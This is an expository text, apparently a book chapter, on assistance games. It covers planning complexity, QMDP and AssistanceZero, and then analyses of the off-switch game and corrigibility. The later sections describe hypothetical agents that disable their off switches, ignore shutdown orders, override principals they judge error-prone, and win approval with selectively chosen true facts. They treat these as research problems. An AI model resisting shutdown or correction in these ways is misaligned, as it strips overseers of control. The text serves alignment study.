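The proof turns logical formulas into assistance problems. One such formula is "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. Deciding whether formulas of this kind are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the matching assistance problem, the principal's hidden goal is one of the two bracketed clauses, chosen at random. The principal sets x by flipping a coin, the agent then sets y, and the reward is 1 if the hidden clause is true.

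Here the agent can always earn the reward by setting y to the opposite of x, which makes both clauses true. If the statement began "there is a y such that for every x", the agent would have to set y first. Setting y to true would always satisfy the first clause but would satisfy the second only half the time, for an expected reward of 0.75. In general, the agent can achieve an expected reward of 1 only when the statement is true. Any method that solved hidden-goal MDPs efficiently would therefore also decide these statements efficiently.

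Fern and colleagues call such problems "quite pathological", because the principal's coin flips provide no evidence about the goal until it is too late to help. People's actions usually provide some evidence earlier.

Planning becomes harder still when each player can see things the other cannot. Neither player can work out what the other believes, so a joint plan has to specify an action for every private history each player might have. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete even with two players, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no efficient algorithm. A partially observable assistance game is at least as hard, since it includes every decentralised POMDP as the special case where only one goal is possible. The coordinator described earlier can reduce an ordinary assistance game to a POMDP because the principal in that game sees everything the agent sees.

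### Helper actions and the entropy bound

Because the hardest cases are unlike ordinary assistance, Fern and colleagues look for a narrower model with better guarantees. In a helper-action MDP, the agent offers help before each of the principal's actions, for example by opening a door or suggesting a folder. If the offered action is acceptable for the principal's goal, the principal takes it and both earn a reward of 1. Otherwise, the principal ignores the offer and loses nothing. The model assumes that the principal is competent without help and never turns down useful help.

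Finding an optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule performs nearly as well. The agent tracks which goals are consistent with the principal's behaviour so far, then offers the action acceptable under the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. The rule is short-sighted because the agent considers only whether the principal will accept the next offer.

Each rejected offer at least halves the probability that remains in play. If the offered action was acceptable under half or more of that probability, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it was acceptable under less than half, then so was the action that the principal took instead, because otherwise the agent would have offered that one. After n rejections, the remaining goals therefore have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so n can be at most log₂(1/P(g)).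 Averaging over the goals gives

expected number of rejected offers ≤ Σ_g P(g) log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior in bits. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) published an earlier version of this result in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*.

If a user might want any of eight equally likely folders, the entropy is 3 bits, so the agent wastes at most three offers, however long the task is. If one folder has a probability of one half and the other seven share the rest equally, the agent wastes at most 2.4 offers on average. No rule can do much better in general. When eight equally likely folders lie at the ends of a path that forks three times, any agent on average guesses wrong at half of the forks and wastes 1.5 offers.

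The bound is larger when the agent's prior gives the true goal a lower probability. If that probability is 1/64, the agent may waste six offers before it has ruled out the alternatives. An agent that treats all goals as equally likely never wastes more than log₂ of the number of goals, whatever the true probabilities are. But if the prior gives the true goal zero probability, the bound is infinite.

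All this depends on unwanted help being harmless. In a helper-action MDP, an agent that opens the wrong door loses only the chance to open the right one, whereas the wrong drink in the earlier example had a reward of −10.

### QMDP and free information

For tasks in which help can do harm, Fern and colleagues use a more general rule known as QMDP. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

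where Q_θ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for a known goal θ. The agent can compute these values by solving one ordinary MDP for each goal, which is far easier than planning over beliefs. The averaging rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested in mazes works in the same way, so QMDP also assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after the next action and never pays for information.

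In the original drinks example, the agent's best action is to ask. Suppose it can also wait for one step, which incurs a penalty of 0.5 and gives it no information.

| Action | Value under QMDP | What the agent can really expect |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then make the right drink | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 9.5 | At most 8.5 |

QMDP ranks waiting highest, although the agent's best move after waiting is to ask, for a total of 8.5. Because waiting hasn't changed its belief, a QMDP agent waits again instead of asking, despite the penalty for each step of waiting.

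This flaw does little harm when the principal's ordinary behaviour reveals the goal. Fern and colleagues tested approximate versions of QMDP with 12 computer science students in two simple games. In the first, participants crossed a grid to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door at every step unless the agent had already opened the right one. The agent saved them 51% to 55% of the actions needed for the shortest unassisted route. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an agent that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the second game, participants cooked one of eight dishes, and the agent saved them 54% to 64% of their actions. The researchers didn't let the agent pour ingredients into the bowl, because it couldn't have undone a mistake.

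A planner can correct some of QMDP's short-sightedness by searching a few steps ahead and using QMDP only to score the positions at the end of the search. With simulated users, this raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, the search made almost no difference.

Fern and colleagues also tried a more practical task, in which the agent suggests three folders when someone opens or saves a file and updates its suggestions after each click. They used records of 810 real requests on a computer with 226 folders, and simulated a user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the route to the target folder. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an earlier program that made its suggestions only once and 2.6 for the Windows default. Real users might overlook a useful suggestion, so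 they would probably save fewer clicks.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni et al., 2017) applied QMDP to a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. Most earlier systems tried to predict the user's goal and helped only once confidence in the prediction was high. When people used the arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork, one such system helped only 31% of the time. The QMDP agent helped from the start by pointing the fork down and moving it towards all three bites. The 22 participants in the analysis finished faster and succeeded more often with the QMDP agent than with the older system or no help, and they ranked it above the older system.

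Javdani and colleagues argue that QMDP suits this task because people steer continuously, so evidence keeps arriving without any effort by the agent. An agent that valued information might move the arm somewhere unhelpful just to see how the user reacted, which people would probably find annoying.

Users did not always welcome the extra help. In an easier test, ten people used the arm to pick up objects. The QMDP agent was again faster, but participants felt less in control and leaned towards the older system. One complained, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." In the food task, the camera sometimes misjudged where a bite was, and the agent then kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. The agent's possible goals included only the positions the camera had reported, so it could not interpret the correction properly.

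### A faster update for two-player planning

QMDP finds a policy for the agent alone. The coordinator can find an optimal policy pair, but only by searching every rule it could give the principal, where a rule assigns an action to each goal. With three actions and six goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. If the agent also has three actions, the coordinator has 729 × 3 = 2,187 options at every step.

Malik and colleagues remove the rules from this calculation by changing the Bellman update. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, so when it considers a plan for the agent, it already knows how the agent would respond to each of the principal's actions. The principal knows the goal, so the algorithm can compute the principal's best action directly. Let σ be a plan in which the agent first takes action aᴿ and then, if the principal takes action aᴴ, continues with the plan σ(aᴴ).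 The value of this plan in state s under goal θ is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_{aᴴ} Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_{σ(aᴴ)}(s′, θ)

At belief b, the plan has value Σ_θ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ). Each goal contributes a separate term to this sum, so the algorithm can find the best rule one goal at a time. In the example, it compares three actions for each of six goals, or 18 values, instead of 729 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are still optimal.

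The table shows how long each method took to solve a small cooking game with two ingredients.

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified update also works for principals who make mistakes, such as Boltzmann-rational ones. For these principals, the algorithm replaces the maximum over aᴴ with an average, weighted by how likely the principal is to take each action given that action's value.

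Combined with approximate methods, the update handled a version of the game with about 10 billion states. But it removes only one source of difficulty, because the agent still has to plan over beliefs. Adding a third ingredient raised the exact method's running time to five seconds, a much steeper increase than adding recipes caused.

### AssistanceZero

These methods all consider the possible goals one by one, which is infeasible in the Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues, where there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house plans. An episode can last 1,500 steps, and there are more than 20,000 actions, though usually only a few are possible at any moment. The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers tested their agents on houses absent from the training set.

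They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without predicting what will happen next. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. If a block has a 60% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either 1 or −1, and the shared reward also varies with what the principal does. Early in training, most of the agent's blocks are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the data is that building loses points. The resulting agent looks cautious, but it is inactive because it failed to learn, not because it weighed the possible goals.

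The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the agent only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the agent might learn to stop the principal from building in order to earn the points itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and how much reward it brings. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero predicts them. Its network takes in the history so far and has four outputs, or heads:

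- a policy head, which suggests actions for the agent;
- a value head, which estimates the future reward;
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- a human action head, which predicts what the principal will do next.

To choose an action, the agent simulates many futures. At each step of a simulation, it picks its own action, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried. It samples the principal's action from the network's prediction, works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. When it reaches a history it has not considered before, it uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward and updates its estimates for the actions that led there. After the simulations, it chooses an action to take, favouring those it explored most.

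During training, the true plan and the principal's actual moves are available as targets for the two prediction heads. The value head learns to match the rewards that followed, and the policy head learns to imitate the search.

The goal head serves as the belief, but the network learns it from examples instead of computing it with Bayes' rule. It gives a separate probability for each position, which can lose information, as in the earlier example of the two cells. This matters less here because the reward is a sum over positions, so separate probabilities are enough to compute the expected reward of placing a block. The network also makes new predictions after each simulated action by the principal, so the search, unlike QMDP, can account for what the agent might learn later.

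The table shows the average results for 1,000 houses, with a simulated principal.

| Agent | Share of house completed | Principal's building actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

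With AssistanceZero, the principal completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The policy head alone does just as well after training (last row), so the search is useful mainly during training. In a separate test, a version of the network that could not remember earlier steps gave the principal no help, as one would expect when the evidence about the goal is spread over the whole history.

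### Choosing a model of the principal

Training an agent in this way requires a simulated principal, and the agent will be useful to real people only if the simulation resembles them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the principal. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, and one of these approximates a Boltzmann-rational principal. Others learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 house-building sessions. The rest used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what the imitation model would do.

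The table compares four of the models with real people. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
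| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people do and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it finished less of the house. Only piKL did well on both measures. When the researchers trained an agent with each model and tested it with all the others, piKL produced the best agents overall and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. In a task this complex, the Boltzmann-rational model that much of the theory relies on predicted people's behaviour poorly.

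Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero, the agent trained with piKL, in a study with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an agent trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation agent and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others itself.

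The study is small, and the imitation agent was a weak competitor because it learned from only nine sessions of a human helper. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an agent trained on human ratings, as most chatbots are. The results still show that an agent trained only with simulated people can help real people with a goal it has never seen.

### Guarantees when both players learn

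AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close it gets to the best the two players could achieve together. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented efficient algorithms with such a guarantee for a simpler game that the players repeat over T rounds. In each round, the principal acts on a preference that the agent cannot see, the agent responds with one action, and both see their shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

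The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward actually earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most if the players had known all the preferences in advance. If regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least a fraction α of that pair's. The new algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

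Checking every policy pair would take far too long, since ten possible preferences and five actions for each player already give about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the agent's policy as a set of entries, each matching one of the principal's actions to a response. For any preference, the principal can pick the entry that works best. Adding entries has diminishing returns, because a new entry can add less when existing ones already serve more preferences well. Functions with this property are called submodular, and efficient methods can find good, though not always optimal, solutions to problems involving them.

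The principal uses such a method to plan both policies and then follows one of them. The agent never sees the plan and learns by trial and error which response to each action earns the most. It has to catch up whenever the principal changes plan, so the method keeps these changes rare. The average shortfall from the 63% target shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for the principal to announce a new plan, halving it takes only four times as many.

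This arrangement requires the principal to run a learning algorithm that few real users would follow. The agent also sees the reward after every round, which it does not in a standard assistance game. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the players' past behaviour, there are games in which any learning algorithm would fall short of the best fixed pair by an amount proportional to T.

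They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e in every game, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

The proof relies on the maximum coverage problem. Suppose an agent can bring one of many snack boxes, each of which suits some of the tastes the principal might have that day, and the principal can communicate only by pressing one of three buttons. The players do best if they assign a box to each button so that the three boxes together suit as many tastes as possible. A simple approach is to choose, for each button in turn, the box that adds the most new tastes. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, so the final gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of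 that coverage, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, and an efficient learner that beat this fraction in every assistance game could be used to beat it in maximum coverage too.

The games in this proof are difficult because the principal has fewer signals than preferences to express. Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response can efficiently find an optimal policy pair in the games it covers, partly because those games provide at least one action for every goal.

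## When an uncertain agent accepts being switched off

The planning methods above assume that the agent keeps running until the task is over. A principal may want to stop it sooner, and an agent that plans ahead usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can achieve very little once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the objective can remove the agent's reason to prevent shutdown.

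### The off-switch game

In their game, the agent is considering an action worth U to the principal. The principal knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, which yields U;
- propose the action and wait, after which the principal either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the agent off, for 0;
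- switch itself off, which yields 0.

An agent that could not wait would act if the expected value of U were positive and switch itself off otherwise. Now suppose the principal is rational and allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the agent's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent's expected gain from waiting for the principal's decision is the smaller of two quantities: P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], which it would lose by never acting, and P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0], which it would lose by always acting. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the agent thinks U could have either sign. In that case it strictly prefers to wait, even when it is 99% sure that the action is good. This is another case of the earlier result that free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, since the agent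 learns from the principal's decision whether U is positive.

The argument requires the principal's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the agent off with probability q, waiting would be worth (1 − q) E[U], which is never more than the better of the other two options. An agent that treats the principal as a source of random interruptions therefore has no reason to leave the switch working.

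The incentive also shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Δ is 0.40 when the mean is 0, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.008 when it is 2. An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a rational principal, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent is willing to wait only if the principal is perfectly rational.

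### When the principal makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not.

A simple case shows how the agent's confidence and the principal's reliability interact. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability p, which is at least 0.5, and −10 otherwise. The principal makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once has an expected value of

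10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the agent waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, so the agent defers only if the principal is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

| Agent's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no errors | Value of deferring, 5% errors | Error rate at which the agent stops deferring |
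|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

The same threshold determines whether an order to stop would change the agent's mind. If p = 0.6 and the principal's error rate is 5%, the order would lower the agent's probability that the action is good to 7%. If p = 0.99, at the same error rate, the probability would fall only to 84%, and the agent would conclude that the principal had probably made a mistake.

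Most people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which the Boltzmann-rational model captures. For such a principal and a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the principal allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. An override is a decision that goes against the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit the agent gets because the principal's decisions depend on U, and the second is the loss it would expect if overrides were random. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a rationality coefficient β of 1, waiting is worth about 0.87 and acting at once is worth 1, so the agent acts. If the standard deviation is 2, waiting is worth about 1.21, so the agent defers even though the principal is just as error-prone.

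Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about the shape of the belief and the pattern of errors. They show that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the probability that the principal decides correctly in each of those two cases. The agent prefers acting at once to waiting when

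P(U > 0) × P(stop | U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] > P(U < 0) × P(stop | U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

The left-hand side is the value that the principal's mistaken interventions would destroy, and the right-hand side is the harm that the correct ones would prevent.

Under this general form, the agent's willingness to defer depends heavily on the stakes. If a bad action is worth −500 instead of −10, an agent that is 99% sure the action is good will defer to a principal who errs up to 34% of the time, instead of 1%. The type of error also matters, because a principal who approves bad actions only weakens the agent's reason to ask, while one who stops good actions gives it a reason not to ask.

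Making an agent less certain than its evidence warrants can make it defer more, but it can also reduce the value the agent produces. In the first example, an agent that should put p at 0.99 but puts it at 0.6 would defer to a principal who errs 30% of the time, and would earn 6.9 instead of 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in simulations that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that inflating the uncertainty does more damage when the agent has more actions to choose from.

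### Costly feedback and repeated decisions

Consulting the principal takes up their time. If this reduces the reward by c, deferring in the first example is better only when e + c/10 < 1 − p. With c = 1, an agent that is more than 90% sure won't consult even a principal who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also subtracts a penalty from the value of deferring. An agent with no uncertainty would otherwise be indifferent about deferring to a rational principal, but with the penalty it prefers to decide for itself.

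*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the assumptions that feedback is free, that the game lasts one round, and that the principal is rational. "Corrigible" here means that the agent accepts correction, including shutdown.

The first extension of the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The agent proposes the first action and the principal tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better by doing nothing for the rest of this round and proposing the other action in the next, which could earn it up to 99. The agent correctly infers that the principal dislikes the first action, but it ignores the instruction to switch off.

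Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the principal also reply "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent on. A rational principal who wants the agent to try something else will now say "wait". "Switch off" therefore means that nothing else the agent could do would be worthwhile either, so the agent has no reason to stay on.

The repair relies on the principal replying correctly, which is harder over many rounds because the agent may propose a long plan with many branches. The principal could instead review one small step at a time, but longer tasks then require more questions. An assistant that asks permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be useless, so the best policy is to take some steps without asking. A reader of the post objected that small steps can also be hard to judge, since someone asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet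 would have no idea what they were approving.

Freedman and Gleave note that the agents in their study that were not fully corrigible typically paused for more information or acted cautiously, and were unlikely to carry out the rejected action. They suggest studying degrees of corrigibility, since behaviour that does not meet the strict definition could still prevent a catastrophe.

### Fully updated deference

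In the original game, the principal's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Suppose the agent in the first example could disable the switch and consult the principal's old emails, which give the wrong answer with probability d. Following the emails would be worth 10(p − d), so the agent would follow them instead of deferring to the principal whenever d is less than both e and 1 − p.

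The problem of fully updated deference is a general version of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it against the work on assistance games at Russell's research centre in Berkeley. Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, explains it with an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This rules out blue paperclips and leaves the other two goals equally likely. If fully achieving the right goal is worth 1, the agent's options are as follows.

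| Option | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Keep making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Accept shutdown | However much of the goal people would achieve without it |
| Resist shutdown, find out which goal is right, and pursue it | Up to 1 |

If an agent has two equally likely goals and can't find out which is right, it would accept shutdown if it expected people to achieve more than half of the right goal on their own. With a thousand equally likely goals, that threshold falls to a thousandth. But if the agent can find out the right goal and then pursue it more effectively than people can, doing so is better than shutdown however many goals there are.

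The agent can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Once it expects no more evidence, it treats its average reward as a known objective, as shown earlier. Yudkowsky adds that an agent can foresee this point and will protect itself in advance.

If the agent has learned the right goal, it may do little harm when it stops deferring to people. It is dangerous if every goal it considers possible is wrong. Alexander imagines an agent that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for their favourite colour. Once they answer, it has no more reason to defer to them.

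*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made a similar argument before the off-switch game existed. It describes an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would resist being turned off by programmers who wanted to stop it drugging people. This is because the agent is uncertain about the facts that its rule for choosing actions treats as relevant, while the programmers' mistake is in the rule itself.

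Gleave gives a more ordinary example in a comment on the 2022 post. An agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may hear "please, no, give me chocolate" and conclude that the person is biased against admitting their real preference. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows formally that errors in the agent's model of the reward can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

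### Russell's reply

Alexander published an exchange in which Russell answered the objection and Yudkowsky responded. Russell argues that the agent doesn't need to resist being switched off in order to keep learning, because "do nothing and keep observing" is an action it can propose to the principal. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is no problem. If it might do harm, for example because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent can't be sure the principal would allow it, so it has the usual reason to ask.

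This works if the agent takes a refusal as evidence that observing would be harmful. The paperclip agent can't, because learning the colour and then making paperclips is a good plan under every goal it considers possible. It can therefore explain a refusal only as a mistake, and the earlier calculation shows that a confident agent overrides a principal who makes mistakes.

Russell replies that a properly designed agent would never get into this position. To be certain of such a bad objective, it would need a prior that gives every other objective a probability of zero. An agent with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it narrowed down the possible objectives. On this view, an agent with the right beliefs does not fail if it eventually acts without waiting for approval, because it does what the principal wants.

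Russell also argues that the prior doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it excludes the true objective but includes another that would give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. People would probably still be far better off than if they had pursued the true objective without the agent's help.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can specify a prior and a learning rule that end up so close to human values. He thinks any rule people currently know how to write would lead the agent to an average objective far from those values. An agent with a perfect rule would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule, so if the rule had even one mistake, that mistake would be permanent.

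Alexander concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of what people want that people cannot correct. Russell's 99.9% example assumes an answer, because it defines the substitute objective by how well things turn out when the agent maximises it. An objective can resemble the true one in familiar situations and still lead to terrible outcomes when a powerful agent maximises it. Both sides accept that uncertainty makes an agent defer on questions it regards as open. Yudkowsky is concerned about mistakes on questions the agent does not regard as open, and the off-switch theorem does not protect against those.

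### Obedience and performance

An agent that accepted every instruction would avoid this problem, but it could never do better than its instructions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measure this tradeoff in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, the principal orders an action at each step, and the agent infers the reward parameters θ from the orders it has received before deciding whether to obey. They define obedience as the probability that the agent follows an order, and autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects from using its own judgement.

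Milli and colleagues mostly study a repeated game in which actions don't affect later steps. The best policy in this game is to choose the action with the highest reward under the average of θ, given all the orders so far. They prove that this policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and that the two are identical only if the principal is rational. As the agent learns θ, it eventually obeys exactly the optimal orders.

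When the principal makes more mistakes, the agent can eventually improve on the orders by more, but it learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence. It must also sometimes disobey to do better, since an agent that follows every order earns exactly what the orders earn. Milli and colleagues consider some disobedience acceptable in principle. A car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

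These results assume that the agent has the right model of what the principal cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, an agent whose model lacked some of the relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the agent more obedient, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Hadfield-Menell finds that an agent whose model omits something the principal cares about can keep making suboptimal choices indefinitely, even as it receives more orders.

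Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent more features than it seems to need. They also find that it helps for the agent to use the single value of θ that best explains the orders, instead of the average over its belief. This agent follows the principal's first order whenever any allowed θ would make that order optimal, which the theoretically best agent might not do. A wrong estimate of the principal's rationality coefficient also doesn't affect its choices, because the error changes the scale of θ but not which action looks best.

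The same property provides a test for missing features. The agent obeys its first ten orders regardless of what it thinks of them, and checks whether it would have chosen each action if it had received only that order. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, an agent with this test earned more than one without it when features were missing, and did as well when none were. But the test detects only orders that the agent's model cannot explain, so an agent with a wrong explanation for every order would pass.

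### Ranking deference above the task

Some researchers try to get deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. A simple approach is to give the agent one reward function for normal operation and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show how sensitive the agent's behavior is to the second reward. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, there is an even chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can prevent this for a penalty of 1. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 6 and preventing the press is worth 9, so the agent interferes. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

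At exactly 10 the agent has no reason to interfere in either direction. But unlike the uncertain agent in the off-switch game, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown doesn't treat it as a sign that its plan was bad. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs a safety layer to counteract a reward-maximising agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds, though not in hostile ones where something is strong enough to break it. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, in part because an AI with a partly learned goal might otherwise resist the rest of its training.

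Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in descending order of importance:

1. deference, which is 1 for waiting for the principal and −1 for acting or switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little effect on how well the agent could pursue other goals;
5. the ordinary task reward, which lies between −B and B.

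The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ set far enough apart that it never gives up a higher-ranked score for a lower one. Suppose the only scores were deference and task reward, with a weight of 1 on task reward and B = 10. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2 and reduces the task reward by at most 2B = 20, so any weight on deference above 10 would make the agent wait. With all five scores, the condition is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

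Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. This holds regardless of how confident the agent is, how often the principal errs, and which of them is better informed. By contrast, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving the principal more information can make an ordinary reward-maximising agent defer less often.

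The guarantee covers only the agent's behaviour. Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. In the earlier example with p = 0.6, an agent that always defers to a principal who errs 70% of the time has an expected reward of −1. To show that the agent is beneficial, Nayebi assumes that the principal stops every action that looks worse than shutdown, given what the principal knows, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. The agent also waits for approval whenever it can, so it has the same problem as the assistant that asks about every mug.

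The extension to many rounds is much weaker. The agent might break a rule now for a later gain, so Nayebi assumes that the margin protecting each safety property is greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and Bα₅. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make M greater than 4.5α₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, meaning the agent weights the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. The bound on the probability of a violation also multiplies errors in the scores or planning by the sum of 1/γᵗ over the rounds, which exceeds a billion after ten rounds when γ is below 0.1.

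Nayebi says the remaining task, measuring the five scores accurately, is an ordinary machine-learning problem. Soares and colleagues had already argued against relying on such measures. They wrote that if an agent's objective conflicts with what its programmers want, penalties for deception only encourage it to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception leaves out. Nayebi's truthfulness score, for example, checks whether each statement is true, so an agent with a flawed task reward could get full marks and still win approval by choosing which true facts to mention.

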